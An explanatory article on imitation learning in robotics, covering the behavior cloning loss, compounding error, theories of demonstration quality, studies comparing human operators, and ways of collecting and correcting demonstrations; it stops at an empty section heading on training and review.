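# The quality of expert demonstrations in imitation learning and how it is inspected

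## Demonstrations, policies and behavior cloning

Imitation learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. It is common in robotics, where showing a behavior is often easier or safer than programming it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares it with reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning, an engineer has to write the reward, which is hard to do well, and the robot has to experiment, which can be expensive or dangerous. Imitation learning avoids both problems but depends heavily on the recordings. A robot that learns to put a bowl on a plate from fifty recordings learns from everything in them, including the operator's hesitations and mistakes.

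### What a recording contains

The *state* is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including the angle of each joint, the position of the bowl, and whether the gripper is holding it. A robot rarely has access to all of this, so it works from an *observation*, which is the data from its cameras and other sensors. An *action* is the command sent to the motors at that moment, such as "move two centimeters forward and keep the gripper open". Researchers often write *s* for both state and observation, and the difference matters mainly when the robot can't observe something important.

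A small simulation in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) illustrates these terms. A robot arm has to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. Each action is seven numbers, covering the gripper's movement, its rotation, and whether it opens or closes. Each observation is eleven numbers, covering the gripper's position and orientation, whether it is open or closed, an estimate of the object's position, and a clock. The estimate has random error with a standard deviation of three centimeters, to simulate imperfect vision.

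A *demonstration* is one recorded attempt at a task, stored as a sequence of states and actions, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) ran their robot arm at 30 steps per second, so even a ten-second demonstration would hold 300 state-action pairs.

The *expert* produces the demonstrations and may be a person, a scripted controller or an already trained policy. An expert isn't necessarily skilled; the people who taught the robot in Sun and colleagues' study had no prior knowledge of robotics. An expert may also have information that the learner lacks. Bedi's scripted controller had access to the simulator's true state, while the learner had only the noisy estimate.

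A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action from what the system observes. It is usually a neural network, and π_θ(a|s) is the probability that a network with parameters θ assigns to action *a* in state *s*. A *rollout* is one run of a trained policy acting by itself, and the *success rate* is the share of rollouts in which the policy completes the task. Success rates are often based on few rollouts. Bedi ran 50 for each trained policy, while Sun and colleagues mostly ran ten. With ten rollouts, one lucky run raises a policy's success rate by ten percentage points.

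### The behavior cloning loss

*Behavior cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the demonstrations as a set of questions with known answers: in this state, what did the expert do? Training adjusts θ until the network's answers match the recorded ones as closely as possible. A loss function measures the mismatch, and Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, give its standard form:

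$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here 𝒟 is the collection of all recorded state-action pairs and |𝒟| is their number. The formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action in each recorded state, and averages it over all pairs. A pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, about 0.7 if it is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The penalty is therefore largest for expert actions to which the policy gives very low probability.

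Robot commands are mostly continuous quantities, and many systems use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions for them. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that drives among pedestrians. The logarithmic formula reduces to squared error, apart from constants, when the policy's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction.

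Where recordings disagree, the prediction that minimizes squared error is their average. Averaging helps when the disagreement is random jitter, but if half the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight into it. Many newer policies therefore learn a whole distribution over actions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of Diffusion Policy, which generates a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then takes a new observation.

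The loss weights every pair equally, so a second of idling counts as much as the second in which the gripper closes on the bowl. The loss also has no term for whether the task succeeded. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) calls this an objective mismatch, because engineers train the policy to predict actions but judge it by what happens when it acts.

The same loss also trains systems without physical bodies. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies it to language models that operate websites. Their actions are pieces of text, and the loss gives filler words as much weight as the command that clicks a button.

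### Distribution shift and compounding error

Each action a policy takes changes the state in which it must act next, whereas a wrong prediction in ordinary supervised learning has no effect on the next input.

Behavior cloning has had this problem from the start. Around 1990, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a converted van by copying a human driver. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back from the edge and didn't show the network how to correct even a small error. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted and rotated each camera image to produce 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 meters out of place, and paired each with a steering direction that would bring it back.

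In imitation learning, *distribution shift* is the difference between the states in the demonstrations and the states the trained policy reaches. Belkhale and colleagues explain that it arises because the policy's action differs a little from the expert's, so the next state differs too, sometimes by much more than the action did. A gripper that comes down one centimeter off may push the bowl away instead of closing on its rim. The policy must then act in a state that few or no demonstrations contain, where its next error is likely to be larger.

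This adds up quickly. If a policy has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step, its chance of staying on the path for 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 300 steps, the length of the ten-second task above, the chance is 5%. To stay on the path for 300 steps nine times out of ten, the policy would have to leave it only about once in 2,850 steps.

The number of steps lost to errors also grows faster than the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the probability that the first error comes at step *t* as ε(1−ε)^(t−1), where ε is the chance of an error at each step, and assumes that the learner is lost from then on. If ε is 1%, a 100-step task loses 37 steps on average (the match with the 37% above is a coincidence), and a 200-step task loses 114, about three times as many. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound that grows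 with the square of the task's length in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

This model is pessimistic because it assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that the policy never recovers. Real tasks have long easy stretches and a few delicate moments, and real policies sometimes recover. One countermeasure is to commit to several actions at a time. If the policy decides once every five steps, a 100-step task has 20 decisions instead of 100, and if each still carries a 1% risk, the chance of staying on the path rises to 82%. The risk per decision would probably be higher, though, because the policy chooses five actions without a fresh look at the scene. A more direct countermeasure is DAgger, short for data aggregation, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) summarizes as a loop: run the policy, ask the expert for the correct action in the states it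 reached, add the answers to the training data and train again.

### Three meanings of a good demonstration

Calling a demonstration good may mean that it completes the task well, that a policy can easily learn to predict its actions from the observations, or that adding it to the training data raises the resulting policy's success rate. Anyone can judge how well the task was done by watching, but measuring how learnable the actions are takes a model or a statistic. Robot builders want to know the effect on the success rate, which takes the most effort to measure because it requires training a policy and running rollouts.

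Belkhale and colleagues report results for a task in which a robot arm fits a square nut onto a peg, with human demonstrators sorted by skill. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations from the better operators succeeded in 36% of rollouts. Policies trained on the same number of demonstrations succeeded in 12% of rollouts when the operators were middling and 2% when they were the weakest.

Sun and colleagues have the clearest evidence that a policy can perform poorly even when every demonstration it learns from completes the task. They scripted simulated demonstrations of grasping an object and inserting a peg, all of which succeeded without a collision. The baseline sets kept the path, grasp angle and timing the same across demonstrations, while each of the other sets varied one of these. The team trained four policies per condition, each on 30 demonstrations. For grasping, policies trained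 on the consistent sets had an average success rate of 87.5%. Varying the path reduced this to 10%, and varying either the angle or the timing reduced it to 2.5%. Across both tasks, the average drop was 70 percentage points.

Their experiment with people gave a similar result. Twenty novices recorded demonstrations, and the researchers replayed each one on the physical robot to confirm that it worked. Ten of the novices then practiced with visual guides for path, grasp and speed. Policies trained on new demonstrations that this group recorded without the guides succeeded 75% of the time, up from 14%. For the ten who practiced unaided, the success rate went from 17% to 15%. Since each demonstration worked by itself, the fault lay in the sets as a whole. The guided group's prediction loss on held-out data also fell, from 0.26 to 0.07, so in this case demonstrations that were easier to learn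 from did produce better policies. These results come from one learning algorithm and small datasets, and a policy trained on thousands of demonstrations may tolerate far more variety.

Successful demonstrations can also be hard to learn from. *DiscoDemo* (2026) compares several automatic sources of demonstrations and finds that two of them produced short, efficient, successful episodes, yet the policies trained on them had limited success. The paper attributes this to distribution shift. The episodes kept so close to one solution that a policy had little to help it recover once it drifted away.

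Whether a demonstration raises the success rate therefore depends on the rest of the dataset and on the policy being trained. For example, the two-hundredth copy of a flawless demonstration may add nothing. Belkhale and colleagues include this dependence in their formal definition of dataset quality.

### Six demonstrations of one task

In an invented example, an operator has recorded six demonstrations of putting a bowl on a plate. The task has four stages: reach, grasp, lift and place.

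| Demonstration | What happens | Bowl ends on the plate? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and steady throughout | Yes |
| B | Correct, but the hand shakes | Yes |
| C | Correct, but with a two-second pause before the grasp | Yes |
| D | Misses the first grasp, recovers and finishes | Yes |
| E | Moves smoothly, but opens the gripper while carrying, so the bowl drops | No |
| F | Same motion as A, filed under "put the bowl in the drawer" | Yes |

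B looks worse than E for most of its length but is probably much less harmful. B's fault is a *perturbation*, a disturbance in otherwise correct behavior. The shake pushes left about as often as right, so it averages out over many demonstrations. E's fault is a *structural error*, a wrong action at a decisive moment, and averaging does not remove it. Bedi's simulation tested both types, with 40% of the demonstrations faulty each time. A mixture of perturbations lowered the policy's success rate from 72% to 55%, and early release of the object lowered it from 63% to 36%. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because each condition had only three training runs. B can still do harm in a small dataset, since Belkhale and colleagues found that noise in the expert's actions did more damage when there were few demonstrations to average over.

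C completes the task, and most reviewers would accept it. But at 30 steps per second, its pause adds 60 pairs in which the gripper hovers over the bowl and the action is to stay still, followed by one pair with the same view in which the action is to close. With one closing action from A included, the policy that best fits the data stays still in that view with a probability of 60 in 62. If that policy always takes the most likely action and has no clock or memory, it never closes the gripper.

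Demonstration D is clumsy, and behavior cloning will copy the miss along with the rest. But D is also the only one of the six demonstrations that shows how to recover from an error, which ALVINN's driver never did. Whether D helps or hurts overall depends largely on how often the trained policy would miss the bowl without it.

F's motion is correct, and F is as good as A for a policy trained only on this task, because that policy never receives the label. The label matters for a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Training a VLA on F makes it more likely to carry the bowl to the plate when someone asks for the drawer.

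## What makes a set of demonstrations good to learn from

Belkhale and colleagues define quality for a whole dataset, and they define it by what happens after training. A dataset is good if the policy trained on it visits the same states as the expert, in the same proportions:

$$Q(\mathcal{D}_N;\pi_E,A) = -D_f(\rho_{\pi_A},\rho_{\pi_E}), \quad \text{where } \pi_A = A(\mathcal{D}_N)$$

Here 𝒟_N is a dataset of *N* demonstrations, π_E is the expert's policy, *A* is the learning algorithm, and π_A is the policy that *A* produces from the data. The distribution ρ_π describes how often a policy π is in each state, averaged over the steps of the task. D_f is a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Quality is therefore zero at best and negative otherwise.

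The proofs use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose the expert spends 90% of its steps on a narrow path to the bowl and 10% beside it, while the trained policy spends 70% on the path and 30% beside it. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15, so the quality is −0.15. If the policy enters a region the expert never visited, the ratio's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite.

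The definition includes the algorithm *A*, so the same recordings can be good for one algorithm and poor for another. It also includes the expert, so a policy that perfectly copies an expert who always drops the bowl gets a perfect score. Belkhale and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every demonstration succeeds, so their theory doesn't cover demonstration E, where the gripper opens too soon.

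Nobody can compute the quality before training, because it depends on which states the trained policy visits. The paper therefore derives two properties of the data that influence this quality, action divergence and transition diversity.

### Action divergence and the cost of early errors

*Action divergence* is the difference between the actions of the learned policy and those of the expert in the same state. Theorem 4.1 uses it to put a ceiling on distribution shift:

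$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_{\pi_A},\rho_{\pi_E}) \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^t_{\pi_A}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_A(\cdot|s),\pi_E(\cdot|s))\big]$$

*H* is the length of the task in steps, and the expectation averages over the states that the learned policy reaches at step *t*. The factor *H* − *t* is the number of steps left. In a 100-step task, a mismatch has a weight of 1 at the first step, 0.5 halfway through, and 0.01 at the last step. Early errors do the most harm because they can change every state that follows.

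If the mismatch has size δ at every step, the right-hand side is δ(*H* + 1)/2, or about 50δ for 100 steps and 100δ for 200. Slow demonstrations take more steps, so they are worse to learn from unless the slowness also makes each action easier to predict.

The weights measure displaced states, though, not failed tasks. Opening the gripper at step 80 of 100 has a weight of only 0.2, but it still drops the bowl on the floor. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so a dataset with a large right-hand side may still produce a policy that stays close to the expert.

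The theorem averages the mismatch over the states that the learned policy visits, but behavior cloning reduces it only in the states that the expert visited. Good training can keep the mismatch small there, but nothing limits it in other states. A dataset can help in both kinds of states by making the expert's actions easy to predict and by including the states that the policy will reach.

Actions are easy to predict when the expert does much the same thing each time it is in a given state. Belkhale and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is zero for an expert that always passes an obstacle on the left and ln 2, about 0.69, for one that goes left half the time and right the other half. A flexible enough policy can represent both routes, but a dataset may contain any one state too few times for the policy to learn a spread-out distribution. They therefore recommend low-entropy experts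 even for flexible policies.

An expert can also look inconsistent because the recording leaves something out. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) gives the example of an operator who watches the gripper from the side while the dataset keeps only a blocked view from the front. The operator has a good reason to close the gripper when they do, but nothing in the recorded images predicts it. Misaligned clocks cause a similar problem by pairing each state with an action from several frames away.

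### Transition diversity and coverage

*Transition diversity* is the variety of next states that can follow from a given state. It comes from randomness in the system, such as a bowl sliding a little differently each time the gripper touches it. This randomness is a problem when there are few demonstrations, because the policy may reach a state unlike any of the recorded ones.

Theorem 4.3 estimates how often that happens. It assumes that the learned policy acts exactly as the expert does, so that only the system's randomness separates them. The next state has *d* dimensions, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. A next state counts as covered if at least one of *N* recorded next states lies within a tolerance ε of it in every dimension. The tolerance stands for how far the policy can generalize. The preprint by Belkhale and colleagues gives the probability of coverage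 as

$$P = 1-\left(1-\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)^d\right)^N$$

where erf is the error function, which gives probabilities for the bell curve. With the tolerance equal to the noise, erf(0.5) is 0.52, the chance that one recorded next state is close enough in one dimension. In three dimensions the chance is 0.52³, or 0.14. All ten samples miss with probability 0.86¹⁰, or 0.22, so coverage is 0.78. Doubling the noise lowers the chance for a single sample to 0.02 and coverage to 0.19. Fifty samples bring it back up to 0.66.

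These figures are somewhat too high. The preprint's proof treats the *N* distances as independent, but all of them are measured from the same new state, and if that state is unusual, every sample is likely to be far from it. Integrating over the position of the new state gives about 0.69, 0.18 and 0.56. The published version replaces the formula with a lower bound, which is negative for these sample sizes and so guarantees nothing. In the corrected figures, noise still reduces coverage and more data raises it again.

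The number of dimensions matters even more than noise. By the preprint's formula, ten samples gave 0.78 in three dimensions, but reaching the same value takes about 2,000 samples in eleven dimensions, the size of the observation in Bedi's simulation. Real tasks need fewer samples than this because the coordinates of a robot and a bowl don't all vary independently.

A second theorem, A.1, shows how randomness can help as well as harm. It uses a more generous definition, in which the policy can handle any state at least as close to the center as a recorded state. Widely scattered recordings therefore leave the policy more room for its own errors. In two dimensions with ten samples, the published formula gives 98% coverage when the policy's errors move the state about as much as the system's randomness does, and 61% when they move it three times as much. Which theorem better describes a given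 robot depends on how well its policy generalizes between examples.

### Randomness in the environment and in the expert

Belkhale and colleagues tested these ideas with scripted experts in two simulated tasks. In one, a point must pass an obstacle to reach a target, and the other is the nut-and-peg task, called Square. They added random noise either to the environment, so that the arm moved a little differently than the expert commanded, or to the expert's own commands.

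Noise in the environment helped up to a point. The table gives success rates on Square, averaged over three datasets, when the test environment had a noise level of 0.2.

| Noise in the environment during recording | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 demonstrations | 27% | 57% | 82% | 54% | 48% |
| 50 demonstrations | 17% | 31% | 70% | 65% | 40% |

Recording and testing under the same conditions explains only part of the peak at 0.2. When the test noise was lowered to 0.05, policies trained on 50 demonstrations still did best if those demonstrations were recorded with noise of 0.2. They succeeded in 70% of rollouts, compared with 40% for policies trained on demonstrations recorded at 0.05.

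Noise in the expert's commands produced less successful policies than noise in the environment. On Square, command noise of 0.02 spreads the visited states about as widely as environment noise of 0.2. With 200 demonstrations, policies reached 73% success with noisy commands and 82% with a noisy environment. With 50 demonstrations, the gap widened to 49% against 70%. The obstacle task showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. With ten demonstrations and a noise level of 0.02 in the test environment, policies succeeded in 90% to 99% of rollouts when the demonstrations came from a noisy environment and in 79% to 88% when they came from a noisy expert.

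If a disturbance in the environment pushes the robot arm off course, the expert's next action is a correct response to the new position, so every recorded action is worth copying. But an expert's own mistake puts a wrong command into the dataset as an example to copy. Such errors average out with enough data, so they do the most harm in small datasets.

The evidence on Square fits this explanation less neatly. The paper matches the two kinds of noise at only one level there. If the same tenfold ratio holds at half that level, the order reverses for 50 demonstrations, with 48% for noisy commands and 31% for a noisy environment. At low noise, the benefit of the additional states may outweigh the harm from the wrong labels.

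On the obstacle task with ten demonstrations, noisy commands alone gave success rates of 78% to 89% across all test conditions, and adding noise to the environment as well raised them to between 93% and 100%. Belkhale and colleagues repeated the obstacle experiments with a transformer, a more expressive kind of network, and found similar problems.

Engineers can add the helpful kind of variety deliberately. DART, a 2017 method summarized in *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), adds noise to the expert's actions during collection so that the demonstrations include states a disturbed robot would reach. The motors receive the noisy command, but the dataset records the one the expert intended, so the noise doesn't add wrong actions to the data.

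*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary expert demonstrations can be insufficient. An earlier proof showed that in some unstable systems, which only the expert's constant corrections keep steady, the learner's errors grow exponentially with the length of the task. No learning algorithm can prevent this from ordinary expert demonstrations alone, because they never show the directions in which small errors grow. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding random noise of a fixed size while the expert acts is enough to prevent the exponential growth. Unlike in DAgger, the expert doesn't have to return and label the learner's mistakes. On a simulated running robot, sufficiently large plain noise did about as well as more elaborate methods that require this labeling.

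### The robomimic operators

Scripted experts are convenient, but people differ in more than the amount of random noise in their movements. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues released robomimic, the standard dataset for studying these differences, with their comparison of learning algorithms in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). Six people each recorded 50 demonstrations per task by remotely controlling simulated robots. The researchers labeled two of the operators "better" (experienced), two "okay" (adequate) and two "worse" (inexperienced). A separate "proficient" set has 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator.

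Belkhale and colleagues trained policies on each group and measured the recordings. The table shows their figures for Square, along with the original success rates from Mandlekar and colleagues.

| Square task | Proficient | Better | Okay | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average length in steps | 150 | 190 | 250 | 350 |
| Action variance | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.061 |
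| Success, Belkhale and colleagues | 58% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| Success, Mandlekar and colleagues, no memory | 79% | 59% | 27% | 22% |
| Success, Mandlekar and colleagues, with memory | 84% | 66% | 45% | 39% |

Mandlekar and colleagues report higher success rates partly because they use the best result from each training run. Their last row is for a recurrent network, which retains information from recent observations.

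Success rates fall from left to right in all three rows, but the first drop is misleading because the proficient set is twice as large as the better operators' set. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists robomimic's published result for half of the proficient set, again with the recurrent network. That result is 67%, almost the same as the 66% for the better operators. Most of the proficient set's lead therefore seems to come from its size, although the two sets share some recordings, so this isn't a clean comparison of people.

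Demonstration length follows the order of success exactly, including on an easier task where the robot moves a can between bins. Action variance, the average squared difference between each recorded action and the mean action in nearby states, does not follow that order. It should be high for inconsistent operators, but on Square the worst operators have the lowest value.

Belkhale and colleagues saw these operators grasp different parts of the nut, and suspect that a measure computed one time step at a time misses these differences in strategy. Slowness may be another cause. Judging by the table's figures for how many states lie near each other, each group of nearby states had only about two to four members on Square. In a slow recording, these may often be consecutive moments of the same demonstration, in which the hand keeps doing the same thing. The measure would then miss most of the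 disagreement *between* demonstrations. Researchers have since tried other measures, including the smoothness of the motion and the mutual information between states and actions.

A policy that learns from slow people is slow, and it can fail by running out of time, because robomimic stops each rollout on these tasks after 25 seconds. On Square, 13 of the worse operators' 100 demonstrations run longer than that. Guo and colleagues trained new policies on the better and worse operators' demonstrations and let every rollout continue for up to 200 seconds. With 100 demonstrations, policies trained on the worse operators' data succeeded in 35% of rollouts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds. For policies trained on the better operators' data, success rose only from 55% to 57%.

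On Square, with a 25-second time limit, it takes 1.55 demonstrations from the worse operators to match one from the better operators. With a 100-second limit, it takes only 1.11. Much of what the field has treated as low quality on Square is therefore slowness, which may matter much more in a factory than in a kitchen. On the can task, the ratio falls only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the difference there has some other cause.

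### Consistency against coverage

Adding demonstrations from worse operators to those from better ones covers more states but makes the actions less consistent. Whether this improves performance depends on the learner. In experiments by Mandlekar and colleagues on the Square task, adding 100 worse demonstrations to 100 better ones raised the recurrent network's success rate from 66% to 73% but lowered that of the network without memory from 59% to 47%. This result is the clearest support for including the algorithm in the definition of quality.

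Guo and colleagues measured the effect of losing consistency. If mixing did not change the value of each demonstration, a set with equal numbers from the better and worse operators would have to be 1.22 times as large to match one from the better operators alone. It had to be about 13% larger than that, and this excess barely changed across time limits from 20 to 200 seconds. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, the policy trained on the mixed set succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the set recorded entirely by the worse operators. These results cover four operators, so the size of the effect may differ for other people.

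Differences in speed probably make demonstrations harder to learn from. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, point out that two operators can follow the same path at different speeds, so the policy has to predict different sequences of actions from identical observations. When they trained a large policy with a method that removes differences in speed but keeps differences in path, performance rose by 15%, as much as they would expect from 2.5 times the pretraining data.

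Variety in the surroundings, by contrast, improved performance in their experiments. They pretrained policies on three samples of equal size from a large robot dataset, then trained and tested each policy on four household tasks. The average score was 0.33 out of 1 with a sample from a limited number of scenes, 0.36 with one from many scenes but few skills, and 0.46 with one that had the full range of both. The policy's observations show which kitchen it is in but not which operator it is supposed to imitate, so different kitchens don't make the correct action ambiguous the way different operators do.

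Differences in path are harder to classify. Shi and colleagues want to keep them as useful alternative strategies, whereas Sun and colleagues' grasping policies mostly failed when only the path varied. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two in *Geometric Entropy*. They generated simulated demonstrations and controlled how much the shape of the approach varied, ignoring differences in speed and object position. For policies trained from scratch, success often rose and then fell as variety increased. Policies trained with little variety couldn't recover when they left the usual path, while those trained with too much mixed incompatible approaches.

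The best amount of variety was smaller for easier tasks, and it shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, since a large dataset already covers many starting positions. With 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety, a real robot arm stacked cubes best at an intermediate level, but it only got worse at putting a toy in a basket and opening a drawer as variety increased.

This doesn't fully settle the disagreement with Shi and colleagues. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language-action model on cube stacking, and its success rate fell almost steadily as the paths became more varied. They suggest that pretraining had already supplied the coverage, so more variety only added conflicting instructions. Shi and colleagues kept varied paths in the pretraining data as well, which a policy learns from before it has that coverage. Varied paths may therefore help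 in a large general dataset and hurt in the small one that teaches the final task, but neither paper tests this directly.

The proportions of different behaviors also matter. The behavior cloning loss weights all training examples equally, so a rare behavior has little influence on training even if every rollout depends on it. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) cites OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that performed better when its developers greatly reduced the share of training data from DROID, a large and deliberately varied robot dataset.

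## How demonstrations are collected and checked at the source

The recording method limits how good a demonstration can be. Some methods store the exact commands that moved a robot, while others store only how a person moved, so software has to estimate what a robot would have done.

| Method | What the recording contains | What software must infer | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm by hand | Joint angles, images | The commands | Operator's hands in the images, fatigue |
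| Leader arm | Robot state, images, commands | Very little | Weak sense of touch, jerky corrections |
| Virtual-reality headset | Robot state, images, commands | Joint angles that match the operator's hands | Misjudged depth, stalls, arms near their limits |
| Handheld gripper | Gripper path and opening, images | Joint angles for a particular arm | Poses the robot can't reach, dropped objects |
| Head-mounted camera | Video of a person | Hand positions and all robot actions | Hands out of view, no record of force |
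| Scripted controller | States and exact commands | Nothing | Too little variety, reliance on hidden information |
| Existing policy | Observations and exact commands | Whether the attempt succeeded | The policy's own errors, few hard cases |

### Recording on a robot

In hand guiding, also called kinesthetic teaching, the operator moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while sensors record the joint angles. The operator can feel contact, such as a bowl touching a plate. But the motors aren't following commands, so training usually treats the next recorded position as the action. The operator's hands also appear in the images but won't be there when the policy runs. One remedy is to replay the motion without the operator and film it again.

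In teleoperation, the operator controls the robot from a distance. The operator may move a *leader arm*, a small replica of the robot's arm, while the robot copies the angle of each joint. A virtual-reality system instead tracks the operator's hands and calculates joint angles that put the grippers in matching positions. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that teleoperated data closely matches what the robot can physically do because the robot carried out the motion. However, every recording needs a robot and a person, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training.

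It also matters whether the dataset stores the commanded position or the position the robot reached. When a gripper closes on a bowl, the fingers stop at the rim although the commanded position is further in, and this gap determines how hard they squeeze. A dataset that stores only the positions reached omits this information.

In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), Li, Cui and Sadigh used three tabletop tasks to compare three of these interfaces: hand guiding, a virtual-reality controller and a SpaceMouse (a desktop knob that the operator pushes and twists). Users found hand guiding the most intuitive, and its demonstrations produced the best policies. But users wouldn't choose it for collecting large datasets because it was too tiring, so the researchers proposed adding a few hand-guided demonstrations to a larger teleoperated set. They didn't test leader arms or handheld grippers.

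Whatever the interface, the policy can pick up the operator's habits. In *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026), a set of interviews with data collectors published by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, a teleoperator in Beijing describes sometimes closing the gripper on nothing by accident, and later seeing the trained model's gripper twitch in a similar way. Other operators held the robot's arms too high at the start, and the robot learned to do the same. These are one worker's impressions, but they match what one would expect from the behavior cloning loss.

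### Recording without a robot

A person can demonstrate a task using a handheld device that resembles the robot's gripper, such as UMI (Universal Manipulation Interface). The recording captures the device's path, but not whether a particular robot arm could follow it. The devices can also be awkward to use. Workers told 钛媒体 that each one weighed 0.5 to 0.6 kilograms and that thin clothes often slipped out, forcing them to restart the recording.

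A head-mounted camera is easier to use, but a video of a person contains no robot actions, so it becomes a demonstration in the sense used here only after software has estimated them. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language-action model partly on hand-motion data that an earlier project had estimated from video in this way. It represents each hand as a kind of robot gripper described by 54 numbers: three for the wrist's position, six for its rotation, and three angles for each of 15 finger joints. An ordinary gripper needs only ten. The dataset marks which numbers each recording contains, and training ignores the missing ones.

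Hand positions estimated from video can be wrong, and even accurate ones don't show how hard the fingers press. They may still help a robot with humanlike hands. After pretraining, CogACT2 unscrewed a bottle cap in 53% of attempts and picked up a playing card in 60%, whereas the same model without pretraining never succeeded at either. Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the hand video, but it made up only one in 19 pretraining samples. The rest were robot demonstrations and artificial motion targets made from still images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the video's effect.

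The same problem affects EgoScale, a system for robot hands that learned from 20,854 hours of human video. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) reports that its training also included matched human and robot demonstrations. In June 2026, the roboticist Alan Fern told the news site Rest of World that the evidence didn't yet show that teleoperation and first-person video could produce robots that work anywhere. Nvidia has since used more than 400,000 hours of first-person video for GR00T 2, whose average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%, according to 易 (2026) in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*.

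Scripted controllers and existing policies need no operator. Simulation accounts for at least 71% of the hours of robot data in CogACT2's pretraining set, and a simulator can record every command and position exactly. But a script tends to solve a task the same way each time, and it may use information that the policy trained on its demonstrations won't have, as Bedi's controller did. An existing policy's successful rollouts can serve as new demonstrations, but keeping only the successes favors situations that the policy already handles well.

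### Corrections in the states a policy reaches

Ordinary demonstrations contain few corrections. Skilled operators seldom make the mistakes that a half-trained policy makes, and collection rules remove many of the mistakes they do make. If a worker has to start again when a shirt slips, the dataset loses an example of how to recover. A similar rule could easily exclude Demonstration D, in which the operator misses the bowl and then picks it up.

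DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, deliberately collects the missing corrections by having the expert label the states that the policy reached, and then retrains the policy. For example, if the gripper comes down one centimeter to the left of the rim, the dataset gains that position paired with the action "move right", regardless of what the policy did next. Repeating the process matters because the improved policy makes different mistakes.

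Human experts find it awkward to choose seven numbers for a robot arm without seeing how the arm responds, so many teams use *takeovers* instead. A person watches the policy, takes control when it goes wrong, and steers the robot back on course, and the team keeps the correction in the dataset. A takeover produces natural motion, but if the person waits too long, the recording misses the states in which a small correction would have been enough. The policy's actions before the takeover also need a separate label, or training may treat the mistake as expert behavior.

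Corrections usually take more effort to collect than ordinary state-action pairs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyze when they are worth it. Earlier theory showed that interaction has no general advantage over behavior cloning if effort is measured by the number of whole demonstrations the expert labels. Li and Zhang count individual states instead. Their method, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one state at random, asks the expert what to do there, and updates the policy immediately.

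Suppose one such answer costs *C* times as much as an ordinary state-action pair. Stagger has the better guarantee when *C* is well below *R*/μ, where *R* is the highest total reward for the task and μ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a 300-step task gives one point per step and the expert can undo any mistake within ten steps, *R*/μ is 30. These answers are then worth collecting even if each costs several times as much as an ordinary pair. If one mistake can break the bowl at the start and lose all 300 points, *R*/μ is 1 and the advantage disappears. This calculation compares guarantees, so actual performance may differ.

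Li and Zhang also tested Stagger on four simulated control tasks. With half as many labeled states, it matched or beat behavior cloning on several of them, although the benefit was smaller on the easier tasks. The experts were trained neural networks, which, unlike people, can label any state instantly. Li and Zhang note, however, that a short human takeover may take less effort than labeling each of its states separately. They also prove that a version that starts from ordinary demonstrations does not do much worse than the better of demonstrations alone or interactive labels alone, which suits teams that already have a dataset.

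### Training, file checks and review

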